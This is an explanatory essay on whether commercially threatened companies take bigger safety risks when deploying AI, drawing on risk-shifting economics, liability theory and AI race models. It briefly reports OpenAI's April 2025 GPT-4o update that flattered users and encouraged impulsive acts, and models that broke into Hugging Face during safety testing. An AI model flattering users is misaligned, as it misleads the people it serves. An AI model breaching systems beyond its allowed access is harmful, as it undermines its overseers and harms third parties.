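# Do threatened incumbents take bigger safety risks with AI deployment?

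## What counts as a threatened incumbent, and what counts as a safety risk?

A threatened incumbent is an established company whose main business is losing, or looks likely to lose, customers or profit to a rival or a new technology. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, has put many companies in that position since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many of them have responded by building AI into their own products. An old idea in economics holds that a company facing failure has little left to lose and so favours financial long shots. The question here is whether threatened incumbents also take bigger safety risks, meaning that they accept a larger chance of harm to users and outsiders when they deploy AI than they would if their business were secure.

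The answer matters partly because an established company can put a new system in front of its existing customers within days. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of AI models already underlie products affecting billions of people, that many of the potential harms fall on third parties, and that developers don't disclose much of what they know about their systems. Profits and debts are far easier to see. If commercial trouble reliably came before carelessness, a regulator could use a company's accounts as a warning sign. Otherwise, relying on accounts would lead the regulator to watch the wrong companies.

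One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when the firms foresaw serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that competition can affect testing, safety margins and release timing but does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it has must show this for the setting in question.

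### Three kinds of threat

The word "threat" covers at least three conditions, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

Insolvency is the plainest kind of threat to an incumbent. Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with more than $1 billion of debt, according to Law360's *Getty Images Files Ch. 11 Case With More Than $1B Of Debt*. AI-generated pictures contributed to its problems, but Tripathi (2026) points out in *The AI Casualty Ledger* that the company had also borrowed heavily and that a planned merger had collapsed. Existing shareholders would lose their shares without payment under the rescue plan, according to EconoTimes' *Getty Images Files for Chapter 11 as Creditors Weigh Restructuring* (2026). Heavy debt gives owners who already expect that outcome an incentive to gamble, because they lose nothing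 more if the gamble fails.

In core-business decline, a company's main source of profit shrinks, sometimes for years, while the company still has plenty of cash and its owners have a great deal left to lose. Google, for example, was in no danger of missing a debt payment when it released its chatbot Bard in 2023. The decline may also be only an expectation. EconoTimes' *10 Firms in EIV's AI Risk Analysis Lose $206 Billion* (2026) described ten companies that an investor, European Internet Ventures, had identified as exposed to generative AI. Together, the companies lost $206 billion of market value while their combined revenue rose 47%. These figures don't establish how much of the loss AI caused, but they show that shareholders can mark a company down well before its sales fall. The date on which a threat began is therefore open to argument.

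A firm can also be threatened because it is falling behind a rival. But a firm that lags in AI may own a growing and very profitable business in something else, while the leader may be losing billions, so position in the race is a poor guide to solvency. The two conditions can coincide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that many AI developers are start-ups running at enormous losses, whose owners probably feel both the race for dominance and the need to survive. It argues that these pressures compound, which is a plausible inference from incentives but is not based on measurements of developers' conduct.

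Some failing AI companies are not incumbents. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, had no older business to defend. It attracted millions of users before Google hired away its founders and licensed its technology, and it has since filed for bankruptcy (Katz McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). Its history is relevant to how financial distress affects an AI developer, but hardly relevant to how disruption affects an established one.

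### Three kinds of response

A company under any of these threats might bet on a high-variance project, meaning one whose possible results are widely spread, whatever their average. It might spend less on safety, with fewer testers, less computing power for evaluations, and a smaller red team (the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do). Or it might release a product sooner, with less testing. A company can do any one of these without the others, though popular accounts tend to call all three recklessness. For example, it could spend its reserves on a project that will probably fail but test the result carefully, or cut safety staff on a product with fairly predictable commercial results.

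Safety spending and the time available for testing can also change separately. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators under pressure from faster model development and soaring computing costs. In those conditions, a level safety budget buys less testing than it used to, even though the company could truthfully report that it had made no cuts.

The most specific report on early release concerns OpenAI. According to TechBriefly (2025), eight people, including staff and outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken several months. TechBriefly attributed the change to competition, including from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Counting days is a crude way to measure testing, since automated tools can fit more tests into each day. The larger problem is that OpenAI was itself a challenger. If challengers also shorten their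 tests, shorter testing is not by itself a sign of a threatened incumbent.

### Business risk and safety risk

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Safety risk here means risk in that sense when the harm falls on users or outsiders. Business risk means how much the company's own financial results vary.

A release can carry high business risk and low safety risk, or the reverse. Suppose a company earns X from a release before paying for any damage, and the release does harm H, measured in money, to users and outsiders. A fraction λ of that harm comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, so the company's result is X − λH. Business risk is the spread of that result, while safety risk depends only on H. When λ is close to zero, H can grow a great deal with little effect on the company's result.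 X can also vary widely while H stays at zero.

Getty's failed merger with its competitor Shutterstock, which Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026) covered using a Reuters report, carried business risk without any obvious safety risk. The deal could have rescued the owners or worsened their finances, but neither outcome would have put a dangerous product in front of the public. The reverse case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update looked commercially safe, and users who tried it before launch had liked it, but it made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

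The size of λ depends on the industry. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts self-driving cars with social media. After a crash, people can usually trace the harm to the vehicle, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo. Harms from social media are so hard to attribute that researchers still dispute them, and the essay argues that market forces did too little to correct the companies. Some uses of AI will resemble self-driving cars and others will resemble social media. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well existing liability law fits general-purpose AI, because responsibility is spread over so many parties. We therefore couldn't draw conclusions about safety from a finding that threatened companies take more financial risk without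 also knowing who bears the losses from the harm.

### How a company decides to deploy

Deployment means making a finished AI system available for use, inside or outside the company. The process has six steps, which overlap in practice: testing, risk review, the decision to release, the choice of scale, monitoring and, if things go badly, withdrawal. Commercial pressure can affect every step.

In testing, the company measures what the system can do and looks for ways it fails. Pressure here shortens the schedule or narrows the list of things to look for. Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing. The next step is risk review, in which somebody judges whether the results and the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders does this. According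 to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. Pressure at this step is hard to see from outside because a company can keep its review body but stop following its advice. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes the result as oversight that exists formally but has little effect on decisions.

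Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the review group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The leaders who choose between a safeguard and a launch date are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one; earlier, it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

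Scale is a separate choice that discussions of "rushed" products often leave out. A company may start with a few hundred testers, a small percentage of users or everybody. It may keep the model on its own servers or publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A hasty release to a thousand people can carry less safety risk than a well-tested release to a billion. After release, the company also makes choices about monitoring, which tends to compete for staff with the next launch, and withdrawal, which may hand customers to a rival. The AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which takes back or disables what customers already have. Recalling published weights is close to impossible because the developer no longer controls the copies.

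OpenAI released and withdrew the GPT-4o update within about a week. The update had done well in formal evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch because users had reacted well. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the company had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI blamed gaps in its tests and its misjudgement of the experts' warnings, and did not mention competitors. Competitors may still have influenced the decision, but companies also make bad release decisions for ordinary reasons, so a bad release should count as an example of competitive pressure only if there is evidence of that pressure.

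### Developers and deployers

The company that trains a model is often not the company that uses it. Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps both terms. A "downstream provider" builds its own product around a model that may be another company's. Google both develops and deploys AI, while a bank that buys a customer-service chatbot is only a deployer.

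Developers and deployers control different parts of the risk. The medical-records company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its internal validation. In hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the tool missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alarms. One of the inputs during training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in effect gave away the answer. Only the developer could have avoided that error, but only the hospitals could see how the tool performed on their wards and decide whether to keep relying on it. A threatened deployer, like the hospitals, doesn't test the underlying model, so it can't cut back on those tests, but it can skip a trial with its own customers or remove the employee who used to check the output.

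### What evidence would support the claim

A single case of a threatened company releasing a dangerous product is only an anecdote. To support the claim that threatened incumbents take bigger safety risks, a study has to compare the company with similar companies not under threat, or with itself before the threat. Preferably it does both, because each comparison partly corrects for the other's weakness. Companies differ in lasting ways, such as culture and the kind of product they make, which distorts a simple comparison between them. The whole industry also changes over time, which distorts a simple before-and-after comparison.

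Suppose a threatened company cuts its testing from 90 days to 30, while a similar company with a secure business cuts its testing from 90 days to 50 over the same period. Then 40 days of the threatened company's 60-day cut reflect something common to both companies, and at most 20 have to do with the threat. The common part may be large in AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported expert reviewers' view that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. An observer who followed only Google or only Meta might have blamed the retreat on a threat to its advertising business, but Anthropic also retreated and has no such business.

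Much of the writing on AI companies does not meet this standard. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports, and found that ethical review had lost authority and that the companies treated deployment as urgent. All four were under competitive pressure, so the study can describe how oversight might weaken but cannot show that the pressure caused it.

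Experiments allow cleaner comparisons but are less realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but a growing risk of a setback for the player who made them. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. However, neither preregistered hypothesis was supported, and the researchers found the effect of race position in exploratory analysis. In their full statistical models, the effect was significant at the 5% level when they controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not when they left that control out (p = 0.113). Players also risked only their own winnings and could not harm bystanders, so the result is closer to evidence about business risk than about safety risk.

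Studies of real companies face two further problems. Incident counts make small firms look safer, because a product with a billion users will generate more reports than an equally safe one with a million. Safety problems can also cause commercial trouble, rather than the reverse. Cruise's safety record helped cause its commercial decline, so a study that only matched troubled companies with accidents would wrongly count Cruise as evidence that threatened companies take bigger safety risks.

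## Why can a bad gamble suit the owners of a failing company?

The idea that failing companies favour long shots rests on limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose the money they put into a company but don't have to pay its remaining debts. Their possible gains have no such limit, whereas creditors can never receive more than the company owes them. This hardly matters in a healthy company, which will almost certainly pay its debts whatever plan it follows. But when a company is close to failure, its owners can benefit from a plan that reduces the company's total value.

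Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the argument its standard form in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*. They observed that nobody would lend $100 million to a company whose owner had put in only $10,000. The owner would owe the lenders a fixed rate of interest and could personally lose almost nothing. If a long shot succeeded, the owner would keep most of the gains, and if it failed, the lenders would bear most of the loss.

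### Shares as an option

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Shares in an indebted company are much like an option to buy the company's assets from its creditors for the amount of the debt. When the debt falls due, shareholders can pay it and keep the assets, or default and let the creditors take the assets. If V is the value of the assets and D is the debt, shareholders get V − D or zero, whichever is larger, and creditors get the smaller of V and D. A wider spread of possible values makes an option more valuable, because the holder gains from the high values and loses nothing extra from the low ones.

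Take a company with assets of 100 and debts of 90. A safe plan leaves the assets at 100. A risky plan turns them into 150 or 30 with equal chance, so their average value is only 90.

| | Whole company | Creditors | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Risky plan succeeds | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Risky plan fails | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Risky plan, average | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The risky plan triples the owners' expected payoff. It costs the creditors 30, of which 20 goes to the owners and 10 is lost. Jensen and Meckling write this as S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂), where S, B and V are the values of the shares, the debt and the company, and 1 and 2 mark the safe and risky plans. Here the owners gain 30 − 10 = 20. They benefit from a gamble that lowers the company's value whenever the debt loses more value than the company does.

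The incentive depends heavily on the company's debt. With debts of 40, the owners would get 60 from the safe plan and an average of 55 from the risky one, so they would play safe. At a debt of 50, they would be indifferent. At a debt of 110, the company is already insolvent, and the safe plan leaves them with nothing. They would then prefer even a plan that yields 120 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, the kind of bet economists call gambling for resurrection. That plan would give them an average of 1, but it would reduce the company's expected value from 100 to 12.

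The option argument therefore fits Getty Images in 2026 much better than Google in 2023, because Google's owners would have borne nearly all the losses from a failed gamble.

Lenders can work this out too, and if they expect the risky plan, they will pay only 60 for a promise of 90. The owners then have 60 in cash and shares worth 30, which leaves them 10 poorer than if they could have committed to the safe plan. So the owners bear the cost when lenders foresee the problem, but lenders may not foresee it. A publisher that borrowed when its profits looked secure, and has since lost its readers, still pays an interest rate set for a company with no reason to gamble.

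Economists disagreed from the start about how much the conflict matters in practice. The finance theorists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had thought it probably unimportant, because investments that raise a company's value usually help both shareholders and creditors. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question. They also credited another finance theorist, Stewart Myers, with the point that debt can make owners invest too little. Suppose the owners of the insolvent company above could put in another 5 and be certain of adding 10 to its assets. The assets would rise to 110, but the creditors would be entitled to all of it, so the owners would refuse. Owners could refuse to fund a safety improvement for the same reason.

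### When outsiders bear the loss

People injured by a company's product, like its creditors, may never get what the company owes them, but the injured people had no chance to charge interest for the risk. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses companies and individuals that cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

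In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L is the loss if an accident happens. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. If the injurer must pay for any accident but has assets y that are smaller than L, a risk-neutral injurer minimises x + p(x)y instead. The injurer therefore takes too little care, and takes none if its assets are small enough.

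Suppose a company can gain 5 by releasing an AI product early. Early release carries a 2% chance of harm costing 1,000, and waiting removes the risk. The expected harm is 20, so from society's point of view any company should wait. But a company worth 500 can lose at most 500, so its expected loss from releasing early is 10. That is more than the 5 it would gain, so it waits. A company worth 100 expects to lose only 2, so it releases. Early release pays off for any company worth less than 250. In the earlier formula X − λH, the cap on what a company can pay makes λ smaller as the harm grows.

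The break-even worth also depends on the liability rule. Suppose that waiting only halves the chance of harm, from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so waiting saves it 1% of its worth, and only companies worth more than 500 will wait. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing. If the courts regard waiting as proper care, waiting saves the full 2%, and the break-even worth falls back to 250. Shavell concludes more generally that the problem is less severe under negligence, because proper care removes the liability.

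Neither rule helps much if victims can't sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to companies that sell AI legal help, many of them young and short of money. Their terms of service often limit their liability. Customers who chose AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer also face a costly case in which fault is hard to prove.

Shavell treated care as effort, but testing costs money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care costs money, an injurer who might go bankrupt may spend too much on it as well as too little. Overspending can happen because the injurer would lose that money anyway in an accident. Consider a company worth 100 with a 50% chance of an accident costing 110. Spending 10 to reduce that chance to 43% prevents only 7.7 of expected harm, so the precaution is wasteful. Yet it raises the owners' expected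 wealth from 50 to 51.3, because they now have a 57% chance of keeping 90. The effect depends on accidents being likely. When the chance of an accident is 2%, the owners almost always end up paying for the precaution, and Shavell's conclusion changes little.

### Very rich incumbents

The judgment-proof problem mostly disappears for the richest companies. In the release example, a company worth 5,000 would have to pay the whole 1,000, so it expects to lose 20 by releasing and waits instead. If a rival's technology halves the company's value to 2,500, it could still pay in full, so its expected loss is still 20 and it still waits.

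*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examined which AI developers could withstand a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. It concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions each, while many start-ups plausibly could not. Those estimates date from 2025, and start-ups' finances change quickly. Even so, the theory predicts the most carelessness from companies with little to lose, including small companies that nobody is threatening, rather than from the rich incumbents.

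The exception is a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage and argues that someone could use an AI system to attack infrastructure and do even more damage. Probably no AI company could cover that alone. Even a giant company can't lose more than it is worth, so when the possible harm is this large, a fall in its value weakens the deterrent. A rich company may also be careless because victims can't trace the harm to it, but that was equally true before its business came under threat.

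Ability to pay may not be the main influence on AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a hypothetical rule that OpenAI and xAI must always hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. It guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run the two companies, would behave much as they do now. This is only an intuition, but it is a reason to be wary of explaining every release decision by the size of the company's assets.

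### Long shots and small savings

A rescue plan and a cut in safety spending are both gambles, but their outcomes are skewed in opposite directions. A rescue plan will probably fail but has a small chance of a large gain, while a safety cut will probably save a little money but has a small chance of ending in disaster.

Which gamble a failing company prefers depends on how much money it needs. Suppose cutting testing saves 5 and carries a 2% chance of disaster, while a new product has a 10% chance of earning 60 and otherwise earns nothing. A company that is 4 short of its next debt payment will cut testing, which gets it through 98% of the time. A company that is 40 short needs the new product to succeed, because saving 5 wouldn't cover the payment. It may also skip the tests if they would delay the launch, since its owners would lose little in a disaster that they weren't already about to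 lose.

A rich incumbent in decline is in neither situation. It can pay its bills, and testing costs very little compared with the profits it fears losing. If it tests less, it is more likely trying to save time than money.

Whether a gamble suits the owners also depends on their other investments. Macroresilience's *Negatively Skewed Bets and Fraud*, a blog post on the American savings-and-loan failures, argues that a 50-50 gamble makes sense for shareholders who spread their money over many companies. It argues that an owner with most of their wealth in one company would prefer a high chance of some gain, even with a small risk of catastrophe. The post reasons from incentives and doesn't test the idea, but if it is right, founders and family owners may be more tempted by safety cuts than by long shots.

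Risk that is skewed towards rare disasters is also hard for outsiders to see. A company with a 2% chance of disaster each year has about an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years. During those years it looks slightly more profitable than its careful competitors and no more volatile. A researcher who measured risk by swings in profit or share price would probably classify it as safe.

### What holds owners back

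A company that survives can go on earning profits, which the example has so far left out. Economists call the present value of those future profits the company's franchise value. Suppose the company with debts of 90 has a franchise value of F, which the owners lose if it goes bankrupt. The safe plan is then worth 10 + F to them and the risky plan 30 + F/2, so they prefer the safe plan if F exceeds 40.

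*Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) explains the idea with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and hardly any franchise value. It lends to a risky technology start-up because its owners will lose very little if the loan goes bad, and its insured depositors have no reason to object. By luck, the start-up becomes the leader of its industry and a very profitable customer. The owners now have something to protect, so they will probably avoid such loans in future.

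The most direct way a new technology could make a solvent company less careful is by reducing its franchise value. Demsetz and colleagues describe how cash machines and money-market funds reduced banks' franchise value by increasing competition, and they connect a similar loss to the risky investments of American thrifts in the 1980s. Suppose a company with assets of 100, a franchise value of 200 and no debt is considering the early release that gains 5. A disaster would cost it 300, so at a 2% chance of disaster it expects to lose 6 and waits. If a rival's technology halves the franchise value, the expected loss falls to 4 and the company releases early.

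For a very large company, halving the franchise value doesn't change the legal penalty, but it may change the reputational one. A scandal that would eliminate a tenth of the company's future profits costs less when those profits are already disappearing. But the company may also need its customers' trust more if it hopes to sell them the new technology. It's unclear from theory which effect is larger.

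Wanting their company to survive can itself lead owners to take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company may fail because of an accident or because it earns too little. Suppose extra testing reduces the chance of a ruinous accident by two percentage points. Owners who want the company to survive will pay for the testing if doing so raises the chance of running out of money by one point, but not if it raises that chance by four. Care can therefore exceed the efficient level when accidents are the main danger to the company, and can fall below even what Shavell's argument predicts when the main danger is poor profits.

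Managers usually make these decisions, and their interests differ from the owners'. Shareholders can spread their money across a hundred companies, while a manager has one job and one reputation to lose. Grossman and Hart (1982), in *Corporate Financial Structure and Managerial Incentives*, studied how the threat of bankruptcy disciplines managers. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, argue that managers' own dislike of risk may offset the excessive risk-taking that deposit insurance encourages. That dislike should discourage managers from bets that will probably fail more than it discourages them from cutting back on testing. If reduced testing creates a 2% chance of disaster each year, a manager who stays for five years has about a 90% chance of leaving before anything happens, and can take credit for the savings in the meantime.

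Lenders try to prevent gambling with covenants, which are loan conditions that may, for example, limit dividends and further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling thought complete protection would require covenants so detailed that lenders would practically have to manage the company. But lenders gain more control once a company breaks a covenant, and *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) offers evidence that this control keeps highly distressed firms from adding risk. Gilje's *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* also notes, drawing on earlier theory, that a company that expects to borrow again has a reason to keep its lenders' confidence.

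But lenders want their money back, which is different from wanting a product to be safe. A lender with first claim on the assets may lose little when accident victims sue, and might prefer that the company cut testing rather than miss a payment. Investors who buy shares in a start-up, by contrast, share in the profit if a risky bet succeeds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that a start-up can lose its investors' backing if its revenue doesn't grow as promised. The need for more money may therefore make an indebted company more cautious but push an AI start-up to launch sooner.

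## Does falling behind a rival make a company less careful?

A company with no debt can still have a reason to gamble if it is losing a race. When the winner takes most of the prize, a narrow defeat pays no better than a heavy one, so a company that expects to lose gives up little by risking a worse defeat. Limited liability gives the owners of an indebted company a similar reason to gamble, because it caps their losses.

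Suppose a laggard trails by 3 points and has one move left, while the leader has already finished. The laggard can take a sure gain of 1, or a gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 4 and an 80% chance of losing 1. The gamble gains nothing on average, but it gives the laggard a 20% chance of winning, while the sure gain leaves it 2 points behind.

Being behind favours the gamble only when the sure gain can't close the gap and the gamble might. A company trailing by half a point would take the sure gain and win every time. With a gap of 10 points, it would lose whatever it did, so it would have no reason to spend money on either option.

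### Choosing a riskier path

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, turned this intuition from sport into a formal model. Two players run a race with no fixed end, and in each period they each choose between an option with predictable results and one with more variable results. The model gives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the predictable option and the laggard the variable one, so it doesn't show that laggards always do this.

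In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson (2004) later modelled the lead as a single number that changes continuously. The players' choices affect how much the lead fluctuates but not its average movement. Each player's income rises with its position, between a minimum and a maximum. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. The limits on income help explain this, since a player far behind already earns close to the minimum and has little more to lose, while a player far ahead has little more to gain. Under a simple condition, both players also take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant. Even in the theory that best supports the idea that laggards gamble, then, a player with a small lead can gamble too.

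A laggard may also choose a worse research path because it is different from the leader's. If it copies the leader's method, the two will tend to succeed and fail together, and the gap between them will tend to remain. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, showed that the laggard will accept a lower expected value in return for results less correlated with the leader's. The leader's advantage then tends to grow, because only the leader is on the better path. Similarly, in the model of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is more likely to pick a riskier route to an innovation even when a safer route would take the same effort on average.

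In another group of models, companies that fall behind become discouraged. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) traces this idea back to patent-race models of the 1980s, in which companies watch each other's progress. The two groups model different decisions. A company deciding how much to spend may give up when it falls behind, while one deciding how to spend a fixed budget may try a long shot.

These gambles need not hurt anyone outside the race. An unusual chip design or an unpromising line of research usually puts only the business at risk. Skipping safety tests, by contrast, mainly lets a company move faster. Speed is as useful to a leader that fears being overtaken as it is to a laggard, so the results on variance don't by themselves show that falling behind makes a company less careful about safety.

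### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, and 0 after any disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

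Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, μ is 1, and e is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one has nothing to lose and will drop every precaution, which gives it a score of 0.6. The highest safety level at which the stronger team can match that score is 0.3. At that level it wins, because the model gives it the tie, but it runs a 70% chance of disaster even though it started ahead.

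In general, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader chose any higher level of safety, the second team would do better by overtaking it. If the lead in the example shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%.

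The outcome also depends on what the teams know. Applying the model's formulas to the same two teams gives these safety levels:

| Capabilities the teams know | Stronger team's safety | Weaker team's safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only their own | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0 |

The weaker team is less careful than the stronger one in two of the three cases. But the stronger team always wins, so only its safety level affects the chance of disaster. This version of the race better fits an incumbent whose lead is shrinking than a company that has already fallen behind.

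The leader is less careful when losing the race would be worse. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled a race in which the winner promises to give away part of the prize. In their example, the leader's safety level doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 if half the prize goes to causes that every team values as highly as its own success. Learning how close a rival is can make a race more or less dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals cut safety sharply when they discover that they are close and compete less when they discover that they are far apart. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

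### When a laggard can win from behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a weaker team that knows it is behind can never win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) gave the weaker side a chance to win in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and this made it more dangerous. Their players are states competing over a military technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more or deploy what it has. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

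In this model, the laggard cuts corners if it strongly dislikes losing and its existing technology gives it a decent chance of winning. Otherwise it waits. Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners near the finish. Runners who are level, like the laggards who trailed by half a point, have little reason to cheat if they might be caught. Those far behind, like the laggards who trailed by 10, give up. But runners a moderate distance behind, like the laggards who trailed by 3, may see a shortcut as their only chance.

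A laggard is dangerous partly because it understands its technology less well than the leader does, so the same performance carries more risk. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, the laggard's most powerful version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, while a state that knew more could deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% chance. A desperate laggard may therefore become safer as it catches up, but one that was waiting patiently becomes more dangerous because it starts to have a chance of winning.

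The leader may respond by also taking more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The leader has no such motive if a disaster harms only the state that deployed the technology, but the laggard still cuts corners under similar conditions.

The result assumes that either side can win in any period and that a state's chance of winning with a given technology doesn't depend on how far ahead its rival is. Stafford and colleagues call these assumptions crucial, and expect that a race in which the laggard eventually gives up would look quite different. For a company, the benefit of a hasty launch similarly depends on whether it could win back customers. A company that is behind gains little from an early release if people will keep using the better product.

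### Races with a shared disaster

Several models from 2026 concern AI so powerful that a failure would ruin every competitor. They disagree about who takes the risk.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a careful leader and a careless laggard. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be extremely harmful. When the gap is wider, the frontrunner pauses at some levels of expected harm because it is confident that it will win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. If the expected harm is high enough, both pause. Armstrong and colleagues' model does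 not produce the split outcome. It occurs here partly because a state must choose between a complete pause and a race, with no option in between, and partly because a catastrophe can be worse than defeat.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models profit-making companies that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, only a "pacing" pattern can occur, in which the follower develops at full speed and the leader runs some way ahead of safety research and then pauses. For dangers in between, either pattern can occur. The risk of disaster in the model depends only on the most advanced company's capability, so a follower adds no danger by moving quickly while it is behind. It moves quickly because it wants to catch up, and its speed is not evidence of how well it tests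 its products.

Forecasts sometimes assume that the follower is less careful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate, and says that this difference is an assumption of the scenario. A forecast based on that assumption can't count as evidence that followers neglect safety.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger disaster would not restrain either side. Suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 10% chance of ruining everyone. A company that holds back still faces that 10% and also gives up the prize. Because it faces the same risk either way, the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours restraint because a leader that pauses reduces the risk. Which conclusion applies depends on whether the rival can and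 will launch anyway. Tan's conclusion also requires that the second company get almost nothing, which seems a strong assumption for most commercial AI products, since several companies can sell chatbots at once.

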